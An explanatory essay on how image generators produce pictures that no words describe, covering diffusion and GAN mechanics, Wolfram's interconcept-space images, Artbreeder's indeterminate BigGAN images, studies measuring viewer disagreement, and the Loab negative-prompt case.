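# Generated images that no words describe, and what they show about how image models represent the world

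## How image generators work and what a region without concepts is

An image generator is a neural network trained on a large collection of pictures to turn lists of numbers into new pictures. Most people use one by typing a prompt, such as "a cat in a party hat". Software converts the words into numbers, and the network draws the cat from them. The network will also draw pictures from lists of numbers that no prompt produces. Many of those pictures have the colours, textures and layout of photographs or paintings but show nothing a viewer can name.

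In July 2023 the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram published a large collection of images that no words describe, in *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds*. He took the numbers that represent the cat prompt and shifted them by random amounts. Small shifts produced strange cats. Larger shifts produced some pictures that still had a hat but nothing under it that a viewer would call a cat, and even larger shifts produced abstract patterns. Wolfram called the regions between and around describable things "interconcept space" and suggested that it holds things for which people have no words yet. A sceptic might say that the model is just failing on input that its training never covered. Which view is right depends on how the model produces the pictures, so this section first explains how image generators work.

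### Generative adversarial networks

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training set rather than the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to label images correctly and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

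For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives each image a score of p(data) / [p(data) + p(generator)], where the two terms are the image's probabilities in the training data and in the generator's output. An image that the generator makes but that never occurs in the data scores 0. In theory, training removes every such image and ends when the two distributions match and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image. The proof assumes a generator of unlimited capacity.

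Real generators fall short of this because they are continuous functions, so a small change in the input makes a small change in the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between the inputs for two handwritten digits and watched a 1 turn into a 5. Even if the training set holds only 1s and 5s, with nothing in between, the generator has to output shapes that are neither digit somewhere along the way, because a continuous function cannot jump. Training can make that stretch very short but cannot remove it.

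A GAN's latent space is the space of all the lists of numbers it can take as input. It commonly has about 512 dimensions (Schaerf, 2024, *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*), and each point in it determines a whole image.

### Diffusion models

Around 2020 the field began to move from GANs to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) described the method that made diffusion models competitive.

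It begins by ruining pictures. Ho and colleagues take a training image and blend in noise over 1,000 small steps, where "noise" means an independent random draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for every number in the image. At any step the result is

noisy image = a × clean image + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1.

The weight a starts near 1 and shrinks. With their settings, it is about 0.28 halfway through and about 0.006 at the end, when no trace of the picture is visible.

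To train the network, the software picks a random image, a random step and a fresh draw of noise, and mixes them by the formula. The network takes the mixture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. Subtracting the noise from the mixture recovers the clean image, so an estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the image, and the network is usually called the denoiser. When many different clean images could have produced the same mixture, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which may look like none of them.

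To generate an image, the software runs the process backwards. It starts with pure noise, uses the denoiser to estimate the noise in it, subtracts a small part of that estimate, and adds a little fresh noise. The original version performs these steps 1,000 times. At first the estimated clean image is a blur, because almost any picture could lie under so much noise. Each step narrows the range of possible pictures, and the blur resolves into one of them.

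The same procedure has a second description, in terms of probability. For any noisy image there is a direction in which its numbers must change for it to become more probable, and mathematicians call this direction the score. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) describes it as a field of arrows pointing towards higher density of data. When noise is simply added to an image, without the reweighting above, a result known as Tweedie's formula links the arrows to the denoiser. *Measurement Score-Based Diffusion Model* (2025) gives it as

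score = (denoised image − noisy image) / noise variance.

If a pixel has the value 0.9, the denoiser estimates its noise-free value as 0.5, and the noise variance is 0.04, then the score for that pixel is (0.5 − 0.9) / 0.04 = −10, a strong push downwards. A good denoiser's estimates are therefore enough to calculate the scores, and the generator makes an image by moving the pixel values in the directions the scores give.

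These arrows are only estimates, and training corrects them only on noisy versions of training images. The network still outputs an arrow for an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in training, but training has never corrected that arrow's direction. Ho and Salimans (2022) also point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the learned arrows need not be the slopes of any single probability landscape. In places, the model may therefore not define exactly which of two images is more probable.

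### Text embeddings and guidance

To guide what the picture shows, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the text embedding, which the denoiser receives at every step along with the noisy image. Stable Diffusion, the openly available generator that Wolfram used, gets its embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, according to Wolfram's *Stable Diffusion V1*. In the version used in CoCalc's *random walks with stable diffusion*, an embedding has 77 rows of 768 numbers, or 59,136 in all. Each row corresponds to one token, which is a word or part of a word.

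Stable Diffusion also works on compressed images, a method from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The denoiser handles 16,384 numbers instead of the 786,432 in a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture, and a separate decoder expands the result at the end.

Several spaces could therefore be called the "latent space", and Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, tested how each behaves. Changing the starting noise mostly changes the composition, though a modest change can produce an entirely different picture. Text embeddings influence content much more, but they are not arranged by visual similarity. When given the embedding halfway between those for a dog and for an astronomer riding a horse, the model drew the interior of a room. A point between two embeddings therefore need not produce an image that is between them in meaning, or one that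 is hard to name.

Feeding in the embedding steers the image, but often too weakly to give crisp results. The standard remedy is guidance. Ho and Salimans trained one denoiser to work both with and without a description, by deleting the description from a random share of training examples; 10 and 20 per cent worked about equally well, and 50 per cent did worse. Their descriptions were class labels such as a breed of dog. *GLIDE* (2021), building on an earlier version of their work, did the same with captions and used an empty caption for "no prompt". At each step the software runs the denoiser twice and combines the two noise estimates, here called e:

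e = e(no prompt) + w[e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

The bracket holds the difference that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale, w, multiplies it. (Ho and Salimans's w is this one minus 1.) If the estimate for a single number in the image is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, then at w = 0 the prompt has no effect and the result is 0.20. At w = 1 the result is 0.30, the plain estimate for that prompt. At 7.5, the default listed in Hugging Face's *Text-to-image* documentation, it is 0.95, far above both of the denoiser's estimates.

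Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever sets the prompt apart, and Ho and Salimans measured the effect with two scores. The Inception score rises when a classifier can label the pictures confidently. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, measures how far the statistics of the generated set lie from those of real photographs, so lower is better. On pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, w = 1 gave an Inception score of 82 and an FID of 7.3. Raising w slightly to 1.3 improved both, to 158 and 2.4. At w = 5 the Inception score reached 421, but the FID worsened to 21.5, and strongly guided samples had oversaturated colours and less variety. The clean, instantly recognisable look of prompted pictures is partly a product of guidance, so it is a poor baseline for judging how strange a model's unguided output is.

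A negative w pushes the image away from the prompt. In the example above, w = −1 gives 0.10, on the other side of the estimate without a prompt. Guidance roughly favours images in proportion to p(image) × p(prompt given image)^w, so when w is below zero, the more strongly an image suggests the prompt, the less it is favoured. This steers away from one kind of content without specifying another, so what appears instead depends on the rest of the model. Many programs also offer a negative prompt, a text describing what to leave out. They use that text in place of the empty prompt, so an ordinary positive w above 1 pushes both away from it and towards the main prompt.

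Image generators of 2026 differ from this description mainly in the body of the network. The denoisers of 2022 and 2023 were U-Nets, which shrink an image and expand it again, largely through operations on neighbouring pixels. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) presented a model with a second text encoder and a U-Net three times the size of its predecessors'. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux use transformers, the architecture behind language models, and some other generators produce an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text. Diffusion models still use guidance, and one network can still supply both estimates, as *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) describes.

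### Four kinds of region

The phrase "region without concepts" can mean at least four different things, and an image from one kind of region is weak evidence about the others.

A "region without concepts" most often means a set of text embeddings that no prompt produces. An embedding is a list of 59,136 numbers that can vary continuously, but there are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so almost every possible embedding has no matching prompt. Wolfram made the cat pictures in the working notebook *AlienImages 06 cat island* by keeping the starting noise fixed and adding random numbers to the embedding of the cat prompt. In another notebook, Wolfram dropped the prompt and filled the whole embedding with random numbers. Guidance amplifies the effect of the random numbers, because it multiplies any difference they make by w.

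A user can also supply unusual starting noise. The denoiser's training includes pure Gaussian noise of a particular strength, and generation normally starts from exactly that. Wolfram tried multiplying the noise by factors between 0.9 and 1. Even reductions this small matter, as the arithmetic below will show. The same experiment also used an abnormal embedding, with −0.05 in every position, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated in its pictures.

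A generator can produce images that lie between clusters of training data without any abnormal input. The GAN with its 1s and 5s, for example, can turn a normal random draw into an image that falls in a gap in the data. Diffusion models have a version of the same fault, which researchers call mode interpolation. In these cases the region lies in the space of images, and establishing that a picture belongs to it requires knowing the training set.

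An altered network can produce unnameable pictures from a normal prompt and normal noise. Wolfram set the weights in parts of Stable Diffusion to zero, or replaced them with random numbers, and asked for the cat again. Some of the resulting pictures had a definite structure but no visible connection with cats. Schaerf's experiments suggest why. She generated two images side by side and inserted the internal activations of one, layer by layer, into the generation of the other. Some layers controlled the arrangement of the picture, others its content, and others its colours and surface. Damage to a layer that carries content could therefore leave plausible texture without recognisable content. Such pictures help to locate functions inside the network, much as brain injuries do in neurology, but they are a poor guide to what the intact network represents because it did not produce them.

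### Why the middle of two normal inputs is abnormal

Intuition about "between" and "near" comes from three dimensions and fails badly in thousands. Wolfram, for example, says the space around his cat image has 2,304 dimensions. We can draw a random point in a space of that size by choosing each coordinate from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

The squared distance of the point from the centre is the sum of the squares of its coordinates. Each of the 2,304 squares averages 1, so the sum averages 2,304 and the distance is about √2,304 = 48. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, so nearly every draw lands between 46 and 50, in a thin shell around the centre. Probability density is highest at the centre, but practically no draw comes near it because the volume there is tiny compared with the volume further out.

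The midpoint between two randomly drawn points lies much closer to the centre than either point does. Each of its coordinates is the average of two independent draws, which has variance 1/2 instead of 1. Its squared distance from the centre averages 1,152, so its distance is about 34. That is 14 units inside a shell whose standard deviation is 0.7, or some 20 standard deviations from where a typical point lies. Just a tenth of the way along the line, the distance has dropped to about 43.5, more than six standard deviations short. A straight line between two typical inputs therefore passes almost entirely through inputs that random drawing would practically never produce.

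Stable Diffusion's starting noise consists of 16,384 numbers, and nearly all draws lie close to a shell of radius 128 around the origin. The midpoint between two draws is only about 90.5 from the origin. Multiplying a draw by 0.9 moves it to about 115, which is 18 standard deviations below the typical distance. To stay on the shell while making a smooth sequence of pictures between two draws, people move along an arc that keeps the distance from the origin constant.

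Text embeddings come from an encoder and do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so the figures 48 and 34 do not apply to the line from a dog prompt to a cat prompt. The figure 2,304 is not fixed either, since the embedding of the cat prompt in Wolfram's notebook has 8 rows of 768 numbers, or 6,144 in total. But the average of two legitimate inputs still need not be a legitimate input, and that alone may explain a strange picture from the middle of a line.

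### Three readings of the pictures

Wolfram interprets some of these images as showing concepts people have not named. On this view, human language covers only a few small parts of a much larger space of possible concepts. His best argument is that a form can be real and regular long before anyone has a word for it. Nested patterns have always existed in nature, and mosaic makers used them in the early 1200s, but by his account nobody discussed them systematically until the framework of fractals arrived in the late twentieth century. However, the analogy assumes that the forms in these images are concepts in the way fractals are, which is what it needs to establish. People named fractals because the same structure turned up in many places and they could reason with it. An unnamed concept in an image model should pass a similar test. The form should recur across different starting noise and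 respond to changes in a lawful way, and ideally the network should also use it when making ordinary pictures. An image can be hard to describe without meeting any of these conditions.

A second interpretation is that the pictures are errors the denoiser makes on inputs unlike its training data. It has to output something, and because training never corrected its output for these inputs, the result reflects accidents of how the network was built. Wolfram provides some evidence for this. He attributes the grainy alternation of light and dark in many of his images to the parts of the network that process neighbouring pixels, and compares it to repeated blurring and sharpening. If this interpretation is right, a network built differently but trained on the same data should produce different images, and such images should disappear when training covers the inputs that caused them.

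The remaining possibility is that the images are remixed training data. Schaerf cites a metaphor from Pasquinelli and Joler, two critics of AI, who describe a model as a lens that remixes information with some distortion. Wolfram's collection, for example, contains many headless torsos, which he traces to fashion photographs on the web. If the images are remixes, the pieces of an unnameable picture should have recognisable sources even when the whole has none. Testing this properly requires access to the training set and a search through it, which is easy for small experimental models but hard for a model trained on billions of web images.

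The last two readings, error and remix, can both be true of the same picture. An abnormal input can cause the denoiser to make an error and build the picture from fragments of its training images. Claiming that a picture shows an unnamed concept requires further evidence that the model has learned the odd form and uses it. A picture that error and remixing already explain doesn't support that claim.

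## GAN images that viewers cannot agree how to describe

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that could generate images of about 1,000 kinds of things, from dogs to drilling platforms. Its images were far more convincing than those of earlier GANs. At 128 by 128 pixels, it raised the best Inception score from 52.5 to 166.5 and lowered the best FID from 18.7 to 7.4. Within months, people were using BigGAN to make images of things that nobody could name.

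### Mixing categories

BigGAN takes two inputs. One is the usual list of random numbers, between 120 and 160 of them depending on the size of the picture. The other is a category, which the software converts into a second list of numbers, the class embedding, and feeds into every stage of the network. Because class embeddings are lists of numbers, a user can average two of them, such as those for mushroom and pug. The average is an off-distribution input, because every training image had exactly one category label.

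Brock and colleagues kept BigGAN's random numbers fixed while moving the class embedding from one category to another. The subject often kept its pose as its category changed, so BigGAN had apparently learned something about pose that it could apply across categories. The researchers also searched for the training photographs most similar to BigGAN's pictures, and the closest ones looked clearly different. This rules out simple copying of whole photographs, but not copying of small parts such as an ear or a patch of fur.

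Later in 2018 the artist and toolmaker Joel Simon launched Ganbreeder, a website that ran BigGAN and has since been renamed Artbreeder. Simon recalls in *Beyond Slop* that using a GAN had usually meant entering random numbers and seeing what came out. On Ganbreeder a visitor could pick a picture and ask for variations ("children"), mix it with another picture, or move sliders ("genes") that changed its ingredients. Visitors could also build on each other's results. In *Why Is AI Art Copyright So Complicated?*, Bailey (2019) crossed an agaric mushroom with a pug, and the site returned six images with different amounts of each.

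The sliders also accepted negative amounts. On the blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane, who trains neural networks and writes about their mistakes, subtracted "shopping cart" from "horse cart". The wheels disappeared and a furry four-legged creature remained. Setting "guacamole" to −100 per cent gave a tower and a cloaked figure. Shane saw a loose logic in these opposites, since small indoor things tended to turn into large landscapes. She guessed that retraining the network on the same photographs might give very different opposites. If so, the cloaked figure is an accident of one training run, and we can learn little from it about what the photographs contain.

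Simon says the images people found by breeding were very different from the tidy examples in the BigGAN paper, and that strange hybrids filled the site's trending page. The artist Danielle Baskin told Bailey that she felt she was discovering images rather than creating them. People picked these pictures out of many because they liked them, so the pictures show that BigGAN can produce such images, but not how often it does.

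One picture made this kind of image famous, although nobody has established where it came from. On 22 April 2019 a Twitter user posted what looks like a photograph of a cluttered pile of objects, with the caption "Name one thing in this photo". Know Your Meme's *Name One Thing In This Photo* (2019) reports that it gained over 29,000 retweets and that a Tumblr user posted a supposed undistorted original. A story spread on Reddit that researchers had designed the picture to simulate a stroke, but Hyperallergic's *How One Meme Reveals the Difference in How Humans and AI "See"* reports that the person behind the claim offered no source when asked. In Live Science's *Why Is This Viral Image of Unrecognizable Objects So Creepy?*, Shane said she was "95% sure" it came from BigGAN. Image-recognition networks trained on the same photographs as BigGAN had given toy shop, bakery and grocery store as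 labels for it. This is weak evidence that BigGAN made the picture, because the networks would probably give the same labels to a real photograph of crowded shelves. The picture can therefore illustrate the effect, but we can't use it to learn anything about BigGAN.

### Hertzmann's account of visual indeterminacy

The painter Robert Pepperell coined the term "visual indeterminacy" for pictures that seem full of meaning but resist identification. *Visual Indeterminacy in GAN Art* (Hertzmann, 2019) applied it to pictures like those on Artbreeder. An indeterminate image looks coherent and realistic at first, but viewers who look closer can't find a consistent reading of the scene. Unlike with some other puzzling pictures, they never suddenly see what is there.

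The definition excludes blurry images, which are only ambiguous. In Hertzmann's view, *Edmond de Belamy*, the GAN portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018, is just blurry. The definition also excludes Rubin's vase, which Hertzmann calls bistable because it has two complete readings, one as a vase and one as two faces.

Hertzmann explains why GANs make indeterminate images by drawing on studies of their layers, which suggest that the early layers arrange large objects and the later ones add colour, texture and lighting. In his account, a generator has to recombine these ingredients in new ways, or it could only repeat its training images. But it works entirely on the flat picture, with no separate solid objects behind it, and its arrangements vary continuously, so an object may be incomplete or lack a clear edge. If the outline of a dog shades into the outline of a loaf, for example,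 the later layers can blend fur into crust. Hertzmann compares the process to filling in a colouring book in which none of the outlines are closed. The parts come out right, but they don't make a correct whole. A later account derives the same result from diffusion models that match each small patch of a picture to training images separately.

On this hypothesis, any powerful but imperfect generator, not just a GAN, should produce indeterminate images. Hertzmann suggested that there might be an "Uncanny Ridge", in which generators at first make more of these images as they improve, then fewer, until artists have to break the models on purpose to get them.

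Some of Brock and colleagues' observations fit this hypothesis. BigGAN was much better at dogs than at crowds or human faces. Dogs are common in its training set and mostly recognisable by texture, while a crowd depends on large-scale structure. Partly trained versions of BigGAN also showed "class leakage", where a picture of one category had properties of another. Hertzmann did not test the hypothesis, and the popular images on Artbreeder can't test it because many come from mixtures of categories, which would be abnormal inputs even for a network that could generate each category well. When the user asks for one category with ordinary random numbers, indeterminate images should still be common if imperfect composition causes them, but rare if abnormal input does. Hertzmann gives no count of how often they appear in that case.

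Strange generated images seem to have become rarer since 2019. Simon writes that each generation of generators gets better at producing what is in its dataset and worse at producing anything beyond it. He also says that newer models lack most of the accidental features that tools like Artbreeder exploited, including negative class inputs, so strange images may have become rarer partly because users lost the controls that produced them. Wolfram's pictures from 2023 suggest that models still produce strange images when given strange enough inputs.

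In an earlier version of the essay, *Visual Indeterminacy in Generative Neural Art* (2019), Hertzmann describes showing some colleagues two of Pepperell's paintings, from 2005 and 2007, and asking how they thought the pictures were made. Four of the five who answered guessed a neural network, though Pepperell painted both years before GANs existed. Hertzmann called this test "very unscientific", and his colleagues may well have been thinking about neural networks already. In *Being alive to the world* (2024), Pepperell describes learning the technique by trial and error, partly by watching for viewers who froze in front of a work and seemed mildly surprised. A person can therefore produce this look deliberately, by hinting at many familiar things and confirming none of them, so the look alone is no reason to think that a network has a concept people lack.

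### Measuring disagreement

In *Toward Quantifying Ambiguities in Artistic Images*, Wang, Bylinskii and colleagues (2020), including Hertzmann and Pepperell, measured how hard images are to describe by asking people to describe them. They used 150 BigGAN images from Artbreeder, in five groups of 30. They chose 120 from the site's most popular images and sorted them by eye into recognisable, "dichotomous" (showing two or more distinct objects at once), indeterminate and abstract. They made the last 30 themselves, aiming for extremely abstract images, by setting every number in the embedding to −1 and turning up Artbreeder's "chaos" control, which lets the random inputs fall further from zero.

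Each participant saw one group of 30 images, for either half a second or three seconds per image. After each image, participants reported where they had last been looking, as an attention check, and then typed a description. The researchers told them to describe the scene and any objects even if the image looked abstract at first. The researchers recruited 70 people online for each combination of image group and viewing time, but only about 20 descriptions per image and viewing time remained after the attention check.

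Software then kept only the nouns, dropped 12 uninformative words such as "art", merged synonyms and counted what was left. From the counts the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of answers is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is one noun's share of all the nouns that viewers gave for the image, and the sum runs over the different nouns. Suppose 20 viewers write one noun each. If all of them write "cat", the only share is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the entropy is 0 bits. If ten write "cat" and ten write "dog", the entropy is 1 bit. If they write 20 different nouns, each has a share of 1/20 and the entropy is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The entropy rises by one bit each time the number of equally common nouns doubles.

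Scores in the study can go above 4.32 because one description can contain several nouns. "A fish or sea creature", for instance, counts as "fish", "sea" and "creature". These are some of the results, in bits:

| Image | After 0.5 s | After 3 s | What viewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | 1.55 | 1.80 | cat, white fluffy cat |
| Indeterminate object | 5.07 | 5.45 | giant snail, robot-looking swan, sea urchin or plant |
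| Horned animal, or several | 3.42 | 4.15 | buffalo, ram, elephant, ostrich |
| Something like a face | 5.09 | 4.58 | face, horse, armour, guitar |
| Extremely abstract, pink | 3.89 | 4.76 | pink, circle, heart |
| Extremely abstract, other | 4.95 | 5.26 | lion, campfire, sunrise |

At three seconds, the lowest score in the set was 1.05, for a pizza. The highest was 5.70, for an image that viewers described as flower buds, stained glass, bunched-up cloth or autumn leaves. These scores are equivalent to viewers using about 2 and 52 nouns equally often.

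Some badly made pictures scored low on the scale. A car that viewers called "distorted" scored 1.76, and a monkey that one viewer called "deformed" scored 2.10. Viewers saw that something was wrong but still agreed on what each picture showed. Structural errors are therefore not enough to make an image indescribable; they must also remove whatever would let viewers identify the subject.

Entropy also depends on things other than disagreement. If 20 viewers all write "cat" and eight of them each add a different second noun, such as "whiskers" or "house", the entropy is 1.72 bits, almost the score of the real cat picture, even though nobody disagrees. A score of 5.70 bits requires at least 52 different nouns, or more than two per viewer, so the highest scores partly reflect how much people wrote.

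### Too little content and too much

None of the 30 extremely abstract images was among the five with the highest entropy. Some scored lower because many viewers just named a colour, as in "pink image". Wang and colleagues concluded that an image can be too abstract to call up many associations, just as it can be too realistic. Pepperell had found the same with his own paintings. Viewers classed them as textures when they were too abstract, and had no reason to go on looking when the forms were too much like bodies or buildings.

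The gap is small, though. One extremely abstract image scored 5.26 bits, while the fifth-highest score in the set was 5.37. People's answers show the difference better than the scores do. A picture that most people call pink has little in it to describe, while the shell-like object can be described as a snail, a swan or a sea urchin but doesn't fully match any of them. The same distinction applies to Wolfram's cat experiment. The abstract patterns from the largest shifts have no name, but this is less interesting than the lack of a name for the hat with no cat under it. Counting the patterns as unnamed concepts would make the unexplored territory look richer than it is.

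### The effect of looking longer

Art theorists have described indeterminate images as simple at first and more perplexing with time. Wang and colleagues therefore expected entropy to rise between half a second and three seconds of viewing for the most indeterminate images. It rose for some, including the shell-like object, but the group as a whole showed no such pattern. Among images that scored above 4 bits at three seconds, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.60 bits to a rise of 1.83, and entropy tended to fall for the more complex images. For the face-like image, "bug", "helmet" and "monster" disappeared from the descriptions with longer viewing, and more people settled on a face. Entropy rose more clearly for dichotomous images such as the horned animal, where viewers had a simple first impression and then found a second interpretation.

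The prediction may still hold over longer viewing times. Three seconds is short for looking at art, as the researchers note, and many participants complained that they had too little time. Entropy may also have a ceiling. If nearly every noun is already different after half a second, entropy can rise only if people write more nouns.

After half a second, viewers of the shell-like object already disagreed about what it was, which complicates the idea that these images look real at a glance and only later stop making sense. Perhaps the lighting, surface and layout seem real at that point, but not any particular object. The experiment can't confirm this because nobody asked participants how realistic the images looked.

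Wang and colleagues also assume that the spread of answers across many people reflects the uncertainty of a single viewer. It may not. If ten people are certain they see a dog and ten are certain they see a cat, the measured uncertainty is 1 bit, although no one is unsure. Their method can't distinguish a picture that might be a horse or a chair from a picture of a horse next to a chair. It treats "snail" and "shell" as being as different as "snail" and "car". And because it counts only nouns, it discards remarks such as "I have no idea", which were frequent for the indeterminate images and are the most direct evidence that viewers couldn't describe a picture.

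The study began as a test of what people like, because some theorists hold that ambiguity makes art more engaging. In a preliminary check, a separate group of 128 people rated realistic images highest for interest, power and engagement. Pepperell reports that in a follow-up, only about half the participants tended to like ambiguous images more when their entropy was higher. The rest preferred recognisable images.

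### Later measurements with people and captioning models

More recent work has controlled the images more closely but limited the answers viewers can give. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used Stable Diffusion to generate images from five mixtures of the text embeddings for "a duck" and "a rabbit". They used six guidance scales and ten random starts for each combination of mixture and scale, which gave 300 images. People had to answer "duck" or "rabbit", and the researchers compared their answers with those of eight image classifiers.

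As the share of rabbit increased, people's answers moved smoothly from duck to rabbit. So a point between two text embeddings can produce a picture between the two meanings, though it did not in Schaerf's test. The classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" earlier and more abruptly than people did. Raising the guidance scale from 2.5 to 5 made the switch sharper for people and for most classifiers, which is further evidence that guidance pushes pictures towards clear categories. Hu and colleagues cite Hertzmann and count the duck-rabbit as indeterminate, but by Hertzmann's definition an image with two good readings is bistable. Their experiment also permitted only two answers, so it could not detect pictures that looked like neither animal.

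Software that writes captions might be able to replace the 20 viewers, at least for some images. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), models that take images and produce text captioned the same picture repeatedly. Their captions varied more when the images were more heavily corrupted, much as human descriptions vary more for unclear pictures. But for galaxies, whose shapes take expert knowledge to classify, the models wrote nearly uniform captions even when the image was ambiguous.

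*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more general form of this problem. When a model's internal representation of an image is overconfident, its answers hardly vary, so their entropy understates how ambiguous the image is. Rewording the question makes the answers vary more, but much of that variation comes from the new wording rather than the image. The paper's method keeps the question fixed, makes small changes to the image and measures how much the answers vary. It outperformed earlier methods across five models and five sets of questions about images. However, it still measures a model's uncertainty, and a model may be confident about an image that people don't know how to describe.

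## Loab, a face found by asking for the opposite of a prompt

In April 2022 the artist and musician Steph Maj Swanson, who publishes as Supercomposite, asked an image generator for the opposite of Marlon Brando. Her next prompt produced several pictures of what looked like the same sad older woman. Swanson called the figure Loab and described the discovery in a Twitter thread on 6 September 2022, which spread worldwide within days. Loab is easy to describe, unlike the indeterminate images on Artbreeder. The thread is interesting because Swanson took the pictures as evidence that the generator had a place for a person whom no prompt names, and that this place was close to scenes of violence.

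### From Brando to Loab

The first prompt was "Brando::-1". The number after the colons is a weight, and a negative weight sets the tool to make the picture as different from the words as possible. The result looked like a company logo, with a city skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson wondered whether the opposite of the logo would be Brando, so she typed "DIGITA PNTICS skyline logo::-1". According to *Loab* (Waite, 2022), the tool returned four images of a woman with long dark hair and red triangles on her cheeks, each with a different background. The name Loab comes from the lettering on one of them, which resembled an album cover. Most of the four looked fairly normal.

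Swanson then used a picture of Loab as a prompt. Some generators can turn a picture into an embedding, much as they do with words, and draw new pictures from that embedding or from a mixture of several. She combined Loab with a friend's generated picture of a glass tunnel surrounded by angels, using no text, and got violent and bloody scenes. She then combined the results with other pictures and with each other, and wrote that almost all the images produced this way contained a recognisable Loab.

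Some of these were harmless, such as Loab as a bee or as the video game character Kirby. When Swanson added text asking for one of the blue-skinned people from the film *Avatar*, the red patches on Loab's cheeks turned blue. PetaPixel's *AI Image Pioneer Behind Infamous ‘Loab’ Character Quits Industry* (2024) reports that the face sometimes vanished for a few generations of crossing and then came back, which Swanson called "the spookiest" part.

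### Why a prompt has no opposite

A negative weight in the guidance formula moves the picture away from the prompt without specifying what to move toward. Stable Diffusion's compressed pictures, for example, have 16,384 dimensions. Only one direction leads straight away from a given point, but a step in any of the 16,383 directions at right angles to it also increases the distance, so almost any picture fits the description "away from Brando".

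*Compositional Visual Generation and Inference with Energy Based Models* (2020) shows what goes wrong when a model is given only a negated concept. Suppose that the images of some concept cluster around 0 on a line, with probability proportional to exp(−x²/2). The obvious way to negate the concept is to take the reciprocal, exp(x²/2). That function equals 1 at x = 0, about 7.4 at x = 2 and about 2,981 at x = 4. It grows without limit, so its total is infinite and it is not a probability distribution. More extreme images always score higher. According to the paper, this kind of negation leads to "chaotic textures", so the researchers' experiments combined the negated concept with a second one that the picture should show.

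For diffusion models, *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) writes "B but not A" as

p(image | not A, B) ∝ p(image) × p(B | image) / p(A | image).

Swanson's prompts had an A and no B. Without B, the formula favours images that are common and that suggest A as little as possible. Suppose that faces make up 20 per cent of a model's images and landscapes 5 per cent, and that neither looks at all like a logo. Faces will then come out four times as often as landscapes, although the prompt mentioned neither. Swanson gave Tisdale a similar explanation in *She Looks Like a Nice Computer-Generated Lady Having Some Rough Times* (2022), saying that she was not surprised to get a face because so many images contain one. Another model could therefore give a different "opposite" of the same logo.

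The computer scientist Matthew Skala proposed a geometric explanation, which Full-Stack Media Ecology's *The Helens of Baskerville* illustrates with an oval. Wherever you start inside it, the furthest point lies near one of the two ends, so a great many starting points share a few furthest points. This would also explain why Swanson did not get back to Brando. On a line from 0 to 10, the furthest point from 3 is 10, but the furthest point from 10 is 0. (She had also negated a short description of the logo rather than the logo itself, so there was little reason to expect a round trip.)

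If Skala is right, unrelated negative prompts should keep leading to the same few pictures. The thread doesn't show this. A correction added to the *Helens of Baskerville* post points out that Loab came from a single negative prompt, and that the other negative prompt in the story produced a logo. Skala also conceded that the geometry doesn't explain why the result was this face or why it was unpleasant. In *Loab, an AI horror story*, the journalist Max Read suggested that a tool built to make attractive pictures will have unpleasant ones furthest from most prompts. That is possible, but asking for the opposite of Brando produced a bland logo rather than an unpleasant picture.

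It is also unclear what the tool did with the "−1". It may have subtracted the prompt's effect from the denoiser's estimates, or it may have reversed the sign of every number in the text embedding, which would be an input unlike those the model was trained on. Only the first fits the formula above. Negative prompts remain imperfect even in newer generators. *VSF* (2025) notes that when a model generates an image in very few steps, the image may show features of the prompt it was supposed to avoid.

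### Does the model have a stable place for this face?

The four original pictures are the best evidence that it does. If each started from different noise, as is usual, the same face appeared from four different starting points, which is one thing we should expect of an unnamed concept. But four pictures from one prompt are a small sample, and Tisdale's article describes characters like Loab as "pretty common" in generated images.

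Swanson also told PC Gamer, in *AI image generator births the horrific 'first cryptid of the latent space'*, that most celebrities become more distorted when their pictures go through a generator as image prompts, while Loab stays much the same over several generations. She gave no counts, and the comparison is not quite fair, because people know what a celebrity looks like and notice a slightly wrong nose. Loab has no original to compare with, so dark hair, red cheeks and a miserable expression are enough for a match. Read found that many figures in the thread did not look much like Loab, and he was not surprised that a few traits survived when Swanson kept feeding in pictures that had them.

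The reappearances are harder to dismiss, because the face had apparently gone from the pictures Swanson was crossing. But an embedding may preserve traits that a viewer overlooks, and crossing two pictures could make those traits visible again. Swanson was also looking for Loab among a very large number of pictures, where a few sad women with dark hair could turn up by chance. By September she had at least a thousand with some trace of the face, and she later said she had been "so obsessed" with the character, according to the South China Morning Post's *Viral AI artist says using artificial intelligence to create art*.

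A fair test would put several other generated faces through the same crossings and ask people who had never heard of Loab to match the resulting images to the original faces. Nobody can run this test on the original model without knowing which model it was. For the same reason, nobody can check a more mundane explanation, mentioned in the correction to *The Helens of Baskerville*, that the model had "overfit" the face, meaning it had learned some training pictures too closely. If so, Loab would be a remix, or nearly a copy, of photographs that a search of the training set might find.

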